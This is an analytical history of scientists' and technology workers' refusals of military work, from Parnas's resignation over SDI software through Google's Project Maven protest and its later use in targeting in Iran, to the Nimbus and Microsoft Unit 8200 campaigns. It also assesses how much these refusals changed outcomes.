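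Parnas explained his reasons in essays he sent with his resignation and published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can usually infer how it will behave under the loads in between. Engineers can't do this with software, because one wrong instruction or an unexpected input can make a program fail completely. Large programs therefore become dependable mainly through use, as people run into errors and programmers correct them.

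A missile shield could never go through this process. Its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct the program. The programmers would also have to predict what the missiles and decoys would look like, while the attacker could change them. Parnas concluded that even if the software were good enough, nobody could know this beforehand, so nobody could rely on it.

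Other panel members thought Parnas had given up too soon, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them. They finished their report without him and recommended a looser design, in which parts of the system could work on their own if others failed. This design might keep one error from disabling the whole system, but still no one could test it realistically.

The panel evidently managed without Parnas's labour, but his resignation made him a much more prominent witness. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported his argument in July. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he told a congressional committee in December that the country could not trust the software. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said he thought the program was misleading the public and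 didn't want to take part in a fraud.

### What the boycott changed

The SDI office said it had plenty of willing researchers. By August 1985 academics had sent it close to 2,000 applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges*. Dwight Duston, Ionson's deputy, said the office didn't "get excited by two or three universities that don't like what we're doing". In 1988 Ionson's office had $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts, roughly half of them at universities. That is about one university contract for every seven applications the office had received by August 1985.

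Those contracts supported some 2,200 scientists, engineers and students, so about three times as many people had signed the pledge as worked for Ionson's office. The office could still fill its posts from its queue of applicants. Many of the signers were probably in fields that SDI had little use for. At Cornell, the researchers most likely to want contracts worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

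Even a complete boycott by universities would have left most of the program untouched. Ionson's office received only 3% of the SDI budget, and most of the rest went to industry and government laboratories. Some of the university research also had little to do with missiles. Charles describes a Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

Campus opposition did improve the terms of SDI research at universities. Signers of the pledge had warned that SDI would bring secrecy onto campuses, and the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford were angry that Ionson had described their institutions as partners in research consortia. To calm the dispute, Ionson announced that no SDI work on a campus would be classified. The pledge's main argument also spread to another profession. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that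 57% of voting members of the American Mathematical Society backed a resolution against lending SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". About 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual number.

It is much less clear that the boycott changed public opinion. In January 1985, before it began, 62% of Americans polled by CBS News and The New York Times thought that a Star Wars system could work. In November, after months of publicity for the pledge and for Parnas, 58% still thought so. The four-point drop could be mostly chance, and the Union of Concerned Scientists had also been running newspaper and television advertisements against SDI that year.

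Congress did part of what the organisers had hoped. Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider it. The Los Angeles Times' *Hobby Shop Takes Off* reported in July 1986 that Congress was balking at a request for $5.4 billion. Ionson's office received 3% of the 1988 budget, which implies a total of about $3.6 billion. That was still large, but a third less than the administration had wanted two years earlier.

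The boycott was only one of the pressures on Congress. In June 1986 more than 1,600 scientists from government and industrial laboratories asked the Senate to slow the program down, as The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun* reported. They did not refuse to work on it, and many already did. Aides to three Democratic senators had interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found nothing to justify official claims of "genuine breakthroughs". Sweet describes physicists discussing the aides' report at a meeting in April 1986. A senator who wanted to cut the budget could have cited the scientists' request or the aides' report without mentioning the boycott.

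The American Physical Society's study, published in 1987, carried more technical authority than the pledge. Its panel spent many months examining lasers and particle beams, and concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether they could work in a missile defence. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, notes that this cast doubt on plans to deploy a simpler system quickly. The study was well under way by July 1985, when the pledge had just begun to circulate, so it can't be credited to the boycott.

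The boycott didn't end the program either. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the massive Soviet attack that the shield was meant to stop became a much less pressing worry. In 1993, seven years after the pledge's organisers announced their 6,500 signatures, the Clinton administration closed the SDI office and concentrated on defences against smaller attacks.

### Refusal as expert testimony

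In both countries, the refusers' public statements probably mattered more than the loss of their work. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, said that one important aim of the pledge was to let the public know that scientists did not think the shield would work. The eighteen Germans likewise wanted the public to understand what a tactical bomb would do. A refusal can inform the public only if it is publicized, and the Germans had offered to forgo publicity in their letter to Strauß.

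The scientists' testimony was more relevant in the American case. Adenauer could accept everything the physicists told him and still argue that West Germany needed nuclear bombs to deter a Soviet attack. But Reagan's plan depended on the shield working, which physicists and computer scientists were well placed to judge.

A government can look for other experts. About 90 scientists formed a group to support SDI, among them John Wheeler, who had set up the Princeton hydrogen-bomb group in 1951. Its spokesman said most scientists were in favour or neutral. A pledge can't disprove this, because it records only the signers' views.

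The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a survey of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23%, and two-thirds thought it was unlikely to protect the whole population. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The boycott therefore fairly reflected physicists' views of the missile shield but was misleading about their views of the research, which its signers were refusing to do.

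Unlike a survey answer, a refusal can require a sacrifice. The Germans gave up no jobs or grants. Organisers at Princeton expected some signers to suffer for turning down SDI money, and Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he didn't much like funding outspoken critics, even for basic research. But a tenured theorist who would never have applied for that money risked almost nothing by signing. Laboratory staff would have risked far more, since they seldom controlled where their funding came from and a pledge could have amounted to a promise to resign. Their letter to Congress therefore didn't include a pledge.

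## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google's software engineers were in much the same position as the laboratory scientists who had asked the Senate to slow Star Wars down but had not pledged to refuse the work. Google chose its customers, and engineers who turned down an assignment might lose their jobs. A few refused anyway, and thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. Within months Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that its executives had hoped would bring in far more money. Maven continued without Google, and in 2026 it helped American forces choose targets in Iran.

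### What Google supplied

By 2017 American drones had recorded millions of hours of video, and the military's analysts could not keep up. That April Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to have software review some of it. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would label data, buy or write algorithms to detect and classify objects, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The department said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

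Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project day to day. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Cukor saw Google as the "global A team". He first approached Google's AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind never replied and his approach to Brain failed, so he settled for Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. It supplied algorithms for recognising objects in video, and Cukor hoped it would also build the display, a kind of Google Earth for war.

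The contract began in late 2017 and ran for 18 months. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff it was worth only $9 million. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million, and Greene later admitted her figure was wrong. Some cloud staff said Maven was speeding up the security approvals Google needed for larger government contracts. The biggest of these was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth more than $10 billion.

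### The protest

Nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division were the first to refuse. Early in 2018 their managers wanted an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work, but the nine declined to build it. One source told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, then said the feature would be postponed. Another source said only that the engineers had reduced its scope.

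The air gap wasn't technically very difficult, and Google could easily have replaced the nine engineers who refused to build it. But their refusal had an effect that replacing them would not have undone. Current and former employees told Bloomberg News that the boycott by the Group of Nine, as admiring colleagues called them, was a catalyst for the larger protests.

Most staff outside the cloud division learned about Maven only in February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. More than 3,000 people had signed by April, and the total later passed 4,000,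 or roughly 5% of full-time staff. By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Fortune (2018). AI News (2019) reports that many others threatened to walk out.

On 1 June Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

The protest almost certainly caused Google's decision to give up the contract. The executives who made that decision had seen the contract as a way to win much larger ones, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said he had tremendous support at Google, from its most senior leaders down. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, later described the decision as pressing "the reset button" until the company had worked out its own principles. But Google had signed the contract without such principles and evidently saw a need for them only after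 its staff objected.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to refusal. Only the nine engineers and the dozen or so employees who resigned withheld any labour, but everyone who signed the letter might also have left. At $15 million, the contract was worth less than $4,000 for each of the 4,000 signers, which is probably much less than it costs to replace a software engineer. At the $250 million a year that Google hoped Maven would reach, it would have been worth more than $60,000 per signer every year, and the same protest might well have failed.

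Google also dropped out of the competition for the JEDI contract that year. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven* says the reported reason was ethical concerns about how the Pentagon would use AI. But Google also lacked certifications that Amazon and Microsoft already had, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway. If the missing air gap hurt its chances, the nine engineers contributed to the decision in a second way.

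Google's break with Maven was incomplete. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Walker told staff that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new contractor.

### Who took over

Google's announcement gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had competed for the original work, according to PBS News Hour. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place.

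Google's engineers could refuse to write more code for the Pentagon, but they couldn't take back the algorithms the company had already delivered, which also stayed in use. The algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Maven then paid a different company to maintain them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its work for Maven. The company was evidently Xnor.ai, the startup in Wingfield and Gold's *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*.

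Palantir, a company that makes data-analysis software for armies and police forces, mainly took over a different part of the job from Google's, the display, though many accounts say simply that it replaced Google. Cukor had used Palantir's software in Afghanistan, and after Google's decision he rang the company to ask for a meeting. Palantir wanted to do the data analysis as well as the user interface. Over six months it developed a pilot in competition with several other organisations, some of which dropped out. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence from many sources together on one screen.

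Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Google's reluctance helped a company with fewer doubts. Opposition to the hydrogen bomb may have had a similar effect when suspicions about Los Alamos helped to create a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. But Cukor had admired Palantir since about 2009, so he might have brought it in even if Google had stayed.

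### Did Google's exit slow the program?

At first, current and former Pentagon officials feared that the withdrawal could have disastrous effects, Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon*. Work said he was "alarmed", according to The Washington Times (2018), and argued that the project might save hundreds of American lives. By November 2019 Shanahan was much calmer. He said it was better for the withdrawal to have happened when it did than on the verge of a conflict, and that he had been pleased with Google's products.

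The most serious claim of delay comes from a member of the Maven team. During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike. The team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the effort to apply AI to drone video.

I doubt this. Kraus reports no milestone that slipped because Google left, and the strike came more than two years after the contract ended. The technology was also poor for reasons unrelated to the protest. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms because they were useless, and even after improvements more than half of the detections were wrong. Manson says the software remained unreliable for years. Google's engineers might have improved it faster than their successors did, but nobody has shown they would have done so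 in time to prevent the strike.

The budget shows no sign of extra cost either. In February 2019, a month before Google left, the Pentagon asked Congress for $221 million for Maven for the next fiscal year. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2019) attributes the increase to plans to spread AI to other missions, including the analysis of captured documents and underwater sound, and does not mention the cost of replacing a contractor. Maven's budget is now classified, so outsiders can't check what the replacements charged.

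My guess is that Google's exit delayed the program's work on its algorithms by some months, and that Apple's purchase of Xnor.ai interrupted it again. Maven grew despite both setbacks.

### From drone video to targets in Iran

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find "points of interest" for the Ukrainians, who could then decide whether to strike them. The corps sent them 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day. RTÉ reports that Maven also provided targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024.

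The protesters had feared that Maven would be used for targeting, and officials had denied that this was its purpose. Shanahan insisted in 2019 that Maven was not a weapons project. Manson, who interviewed Cukor every week for a year, concluded that targeting had been the intention all along. She also found that before Maven, people had acted at six points in the cycle leading to a strike, and that computers were taking over at three of them. A commander still makes the final decision, but one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the system's suggestions.

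The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. It is unclear how much of that pace was due to Maven. The American command for the region says that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but Manson cautions that a thousand strikes in a day are not necessarily the result of AI.

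One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other reports put the number above 170. American investigators concluded provisionally that the United States was responsible. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old data that still showed the building as part of the military base next door, although a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Officials quoted in the press also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

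In April, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems largely worked as programmed. The Minab strike is consistent with that, since the error seems to have been in the data. But a system that produces targets very quickly leaves people less time to notice that a record is ten years old. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have too little time to check that each target is legitimate.

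The staff who resigned in 2018 can say that they had no part in these strikes. It would be hard to show that their resignations prevented any strikes, or that the school would have been safer if they had stayed.

### How many would do the work

The 4,000 signatures show that many Google employees objected, but not how common their view was in the industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a survey to find out. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that the center emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in the spring of 2020, and that 160 replied.

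Of those who answered a general question about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and just under a quarter were negative. CSET reports that only 7% felt extremely negative.

Their answers depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent, chosen at random:

| Imaginary contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
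|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| The same, for global disaster relief with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle | 19 | 42% |

The other two contracts covered headsets for use with allies and office administration. Twenty percent of all respondents said they would avoid working on the contract they had read about if their employer bid for it. Resigning, threatening to resign and protesting in public were among the least popular choices.

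These figures are uncertain. The 42% is eight people out of 19, so the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The 96% who didn't reply may also have had different views, although removing references to defence from the invitation did not noticeably change the response rate. A larger survey of 1,178 software engineers, conducted by the research organisation RAND in late 2020 and early 2021, also found a substantial minority of objectors, with at least a third of those at three large software companies uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI (ExecutiveGov, 2022).

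The Pentagon could probably staff a project like Maven even if most AI specialists would decline battlefield work, because such a project needs only a small part of the field. A single company has a harder problem, since the objectors may include people it needs for other products. Manson says that many technology companies dealt with this by keeping government work in one department and telling staff who disliked it that they could work elsewhere. Engineers can then avoid military work without quitting, and the company can staff that department with people who don't mind the work. This makes each objector easier to replace and gives the company less reason to drop the contract.

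### The pledge and its removal

Google ruled out four kinds of AI in its 2018 principles:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

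The company also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This was much less than the staff's letter had demanded, which was that Google stay out of warfare technology altogether. It isn't even clear that the principles excluded Maven. Someone who accepted Shanahan's description of it as a tool for spotting objects could have argued that its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. While the pledge was in force, Google also signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

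The pledge also did not stop Microsoft and Amazon from working on Maven. Apple had always shown less interest in military contracts than its rivals, so its decision to end Xnor.ai's work is weak evidence that the norm had spread. The clearest change was inside Google. Shanahan said some engineers on the project there felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues.

The Pentagon responded partly by trying to win engineers over. Shanahan said the biggest lesson was to be open about what each side was trying to achieve, and he appeared on stage with Walker in November 2019. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of a board that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired. The Pentagon had been courting Silicon Valley since 2015, so the protest may have added urgency to an existing policy. The principles had a modest effect on the people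 Aiken and colleagues surveyed. Two-thirds had never heard of them. After a chance to read them, more than half said their willingness to do Pentagon work had not changed, and nearly all the rest said they were more willing.

Despite the new openness, the government began to exempt Maven from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act soon after the controversy. Google also became more guarded. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thinks that layoffs and managers' hopes of replacing engineers with AI have also weakened the staff.

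Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

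Their reasoning resembles Lewis Strauss's case for the hydrogen bomb, that if one side holds back, a less scrupulous rival gains the advantage. The argument is weaker when applied to a single company. The Pentagon already had Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, so democracies would lose little if Google stayed out, unless Google could do something the others couldn't. In that case, its refusal in 2018 mattered more than the history of Maven suggests.

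Manson's account helps explain why Google dropped the pledge when it did. The war in Ukraine had given the military evidence that Maven was useful, AI companies were competing to supply language models to the Pentagon, and people who had worked on Maven returned to senior posts there under the second Trump administration. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

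The norm lasted less than seven years at Google, and rival companies never accepted it. Google's managers made the pledge during a staff revolt, and by 2025 they probably had much less reason to fear another one.

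## Protests against government and military contracts, 2018 to 2025

After Google gave up Project Maven, workers at other technology companies tried to make their employers drop products and customers. The table lists five of these campaigns from 2018 and 2019.

| Product | What staff wanted | Employer's answer | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China | Cancel it | Called it an experiment | Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project |
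| Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service | Stop selling it to police | Kept selling it | Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, and extended this indefinitely in 2021 |
| Salesforce software for US Customs and Border Protection | Reconsider the contract | Kept it and set up an ethics office | Work continued |
| Microsoft's HoloLens headsets for the US Army | Cancel the $479 million contract | Refused | Anduril, a weapons company, took over the program in 2025 |
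| GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Don't renew the contract | Renewed it and gave $500,000 to charities | Work continued |

Google cancelled Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China, after staff protested, but the staff had powerful allies. Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to end the project, and senators from both parties attacked it. A few employees resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. Chinese users already had censored search engines, so the cancellation didn't reduce censorship, though it kept Google from taking part in it.

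Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition two years after its employees' letter, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd and just after IBM had abandoned general-purpose face recognition. American police could still buy face recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, and the suspension didn't cover armies. *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a Guardian investigation, describes leaked documents in which an Israeli military department told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading the photos to use Rekognition.

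Microsoft lost the headset program for reasons unrelated to the protest. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and the Army kept asking for changes.

GitHub's case suggests that money alone doesn't explain these decisions. Google may have found Maven easy to give up because the contract was small, but GitHub refused to drop an immigration contract that it said brought in less than $200,000. Its managers evidently cared more about who chose the company's customers than about the revenue.

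### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud computing to its public bodies. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the terms forbid either company to shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. Protesters say that one clause stops Google from backing out under pressure from activists, according to The Washington Times (2024). If so, Israel had guarded against a withdrawal like Google's from the Pentagon's Project Maven, which followed employee protests.

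That October, Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous letter asking their employers to withdraw from Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. More than 90 people at Google and 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. The contract was worth about $3 million per signer over its life, compared with less than $4,000 for Maven at its original size.

The campaign grew after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza. On 16 April 2024, members of No Tech for Apartheid occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours. In Sunnyvale they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people.

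Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. Its security chief, Chris Rackow, wrote that protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). Google later dismissed more employees, saying it had needed more time to identify people who wore masks and no badges. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, reports that protesters counted about 20 dismissals in this second round, and that Google confirmed further dismissals but not the number. The usual total of about fifty therefore depends on the protesters' count.

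Fifty people were about 0.03% of Google's workforce, and there is no sign that Nimbus lost anyone essential to the project. Google also had little reason to fear that more would follow. In 2018, about 5% of its staff signed the Maven letter, and the company did not punish them for it.

Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But if the contract forbids Google from turning away particular government bodies, the company can do little to prevent such uses. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers.

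The engineer in Biddle's title, Sofia Liguori, resigned in October 2026 partly over Nimbus, which was still running. She had been working on ways to route electricity more efficiently, so her departure took no labour away from the contract. She objected that such work improved the reputation of a company that also sold to armies, and told Breese that she had been "building the nice face of the devil".

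### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had failed to win the Nimbus contract, but it sold cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry under its standard commercial terms. Those terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft had contractual grounds for ending service, which Google and Amazon apparently lacked.

Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, helped start a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil for Palestinians on the company's campus. He told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. In April 2025 two engineers also lost their jobs after interrupting the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations.

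By then The Guardian and the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military relied on Microsoft's technology in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter, citing concerns from employees and the public. That May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

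On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using a separate area of Azure to store phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. SAN's *‘A million calls an hour’* gives the total that July as 11,500 terabytes, or about 200 million hours of audio, held in the Netherlands and Ireland. According to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), sources said the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people.

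Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Later that month, protesters camped at its headquarters in Redmond and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company dismissed four employees. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and not at the customer's data.

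### Staff, journalists and investors

The journalists did most to bring about the decision. Microsoft had withdrawn nothing during a year of staff protests, but it acted seven weeks after the August article. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that the company "could not access" because of its promises to customers.

But the journalists relied on Microsoft staff. Their evidence included leaked company documents, and their 11 sources included Microsoft employees and Israeli intelligence officials. An investors' briefing, *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*, points out that Microsoft could have found those documents in its first review. The employees who leaked them probably had more effect than those who sat in Smith's office, though the protests may have made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story. Neither the leaks nor the protests depended on anyone refusing to work, and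 an employee who had resigned in protest in 2023 would have had no access to the documents in 2025.

The investors' influence is less clear. On 1 July, fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft stock had asked for a report on how well the company prevented customers from abusing human rights. Their request came before the August article, so it may have added to the pressure. Shareholders voted on the proposal in December, ten weeks after Microsoft had cut off the services, and it failed with 26.34% of votes in favor.

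That was a high figure for a first attempt, and Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, had backed the proposal. GeekWire reports that a proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries won slightly more support at the same meeting, and according to the investors' briefing, a similar one had won a third of the vote in 2024. Many of these shareholders were probably worried about human rights risks in general and would have voted the same way without the staff campaign.

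### Where the data went

Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that Unit 8200 hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August article, before Microsoft acted. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, also mentions public reports that the ministry planned to use a competitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the calls are now.

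Amazon was a plausible destination. According to documents described in The Jerusalem Post, Israel had been sending Amazon large amounts of data, including sensitive intelligence, for several years. Amazon told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers ran on its cloud, much as Microsoft had said of customers' own servers. The digital-rights group EFF says that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information.

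The move must have caused some delay and expense. Israel Hayom (2025) notes that Azure had given the unit real-time analysis and pattern recognition as well as storage, and that changing providers would take time. But no one has published a figure for the delay or the expense, or shown that surveillance stopped during the switch. Storage is close to a commodity, and a customer with a large budget can buy it from several companies.

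The unit may not have had to leave Microsoft entirely. The Associated Press had found several Azure subscriptions tied to it, and Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the work from moving to another subscription, according to Value The Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Microsoft remained an important supplier to the rest of the military. No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the military, and was still asking for this a year after the encampment, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

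The effects lasted longer inside Microsoft. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation into its dealings with the ministry, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft France now oversees the office. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts. It also gave employees a way to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. This makes speaking up less risky for the next person who finds something like Unit 8200's archive, provided that the company acts on what they report.

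### The employers' case

When Microsoft staff objected to the Army headsets in 2019, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike. If Microsoft's unelected engineers could veto contracts, a few thousand well-paid people would have a say over national defence that other citizens don't have.

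This is a good argument against letting engineers decide what an army may own, but it doesn't mean that any particular company has to supply the army. Smith relied on this freedom to refuse in September 2025, when he told staff that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The argument from elections is weaker for Unit 8200's archive than for American headsets, because the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections.

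Employers also say that protesters don't speak for their colleagues. Georgetown's 2020 survey gives this some support, since the AI specialists it covered were divided about Pentagon work. Google based its second round of dismissals partly on accounts from coworkers who said protesters had physically disrupted them. Investors were divided too. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the Microsoft proposal, which ADL (2025) described as part of a movement to boycott Israel.

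When employees disagree about a contract, managers have reason to hesitate before dropping it at the request of some staff. But that disagreement doesn't justify making an objector work on the contract, since one person can move to another team without imposing a view on anyone else.

### What changed after 2018

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to explain the early successes while they were still fresh. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took from labour economics five things that affect workers' bargaining power, and judged that four of them favoured AI workers:

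- Their employers sold mainly to consumers, and so worried about public opinion.
- The work needed rare skills, so a company couldn't carry on with a skeleton crew.
- Demand for those skills exceeded supply.
- Workers were willing to act together and, if necessary, leave.

The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few technology workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield expected most of this to last, but was unsure whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether a larger AI community would stay as united.

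Two protests in 2018 were followed by concessions. In April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. In November, 20,000 Google workers walked out over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for the company's full-time staff. A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

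The forecast about talent was half right. Leading AI researchers became even scarcer, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million. But most of the people who had signed letters were ordinary software engineers and office staff, whose bargaining position weakened. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Microsoft announced 10,000 that month and about 15,000 more in 2025. Engineers who might not find another job risk more by protesting, especially since an employer with many applicants loses less by dismissing them.

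Belfield also warned that workers would lose power if companies moved from research to putting existing technology to use. This shift probably matters more in the Nimbus and Unit 8200 cases than the layoffs do. For Maven, Google's engineers had to build something for the Pentagon. A cloud company sells Israel much the same storage and AI services that it sells to a bank, so an objector would have to refuse to work on most of the company's business. A protest is also less likely to drive away a cloud division's customers, because they are companies and governments rather than members of the public.

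Employers also became stricter. Google had started before the layoffs. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, including one against its work with the border agency, and said they had broken its data-security rules. Two days after the Nimbus sit-ins, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff not to "use the company as a personal platform", according to Fortune (2024). This strictness makes it hard to tell whether the community became less united, as Belfield feared. In These Times calls the protesters a small fraction of the workforce, but people who agree with them may keep quiet when they could lose their jobs for signing.

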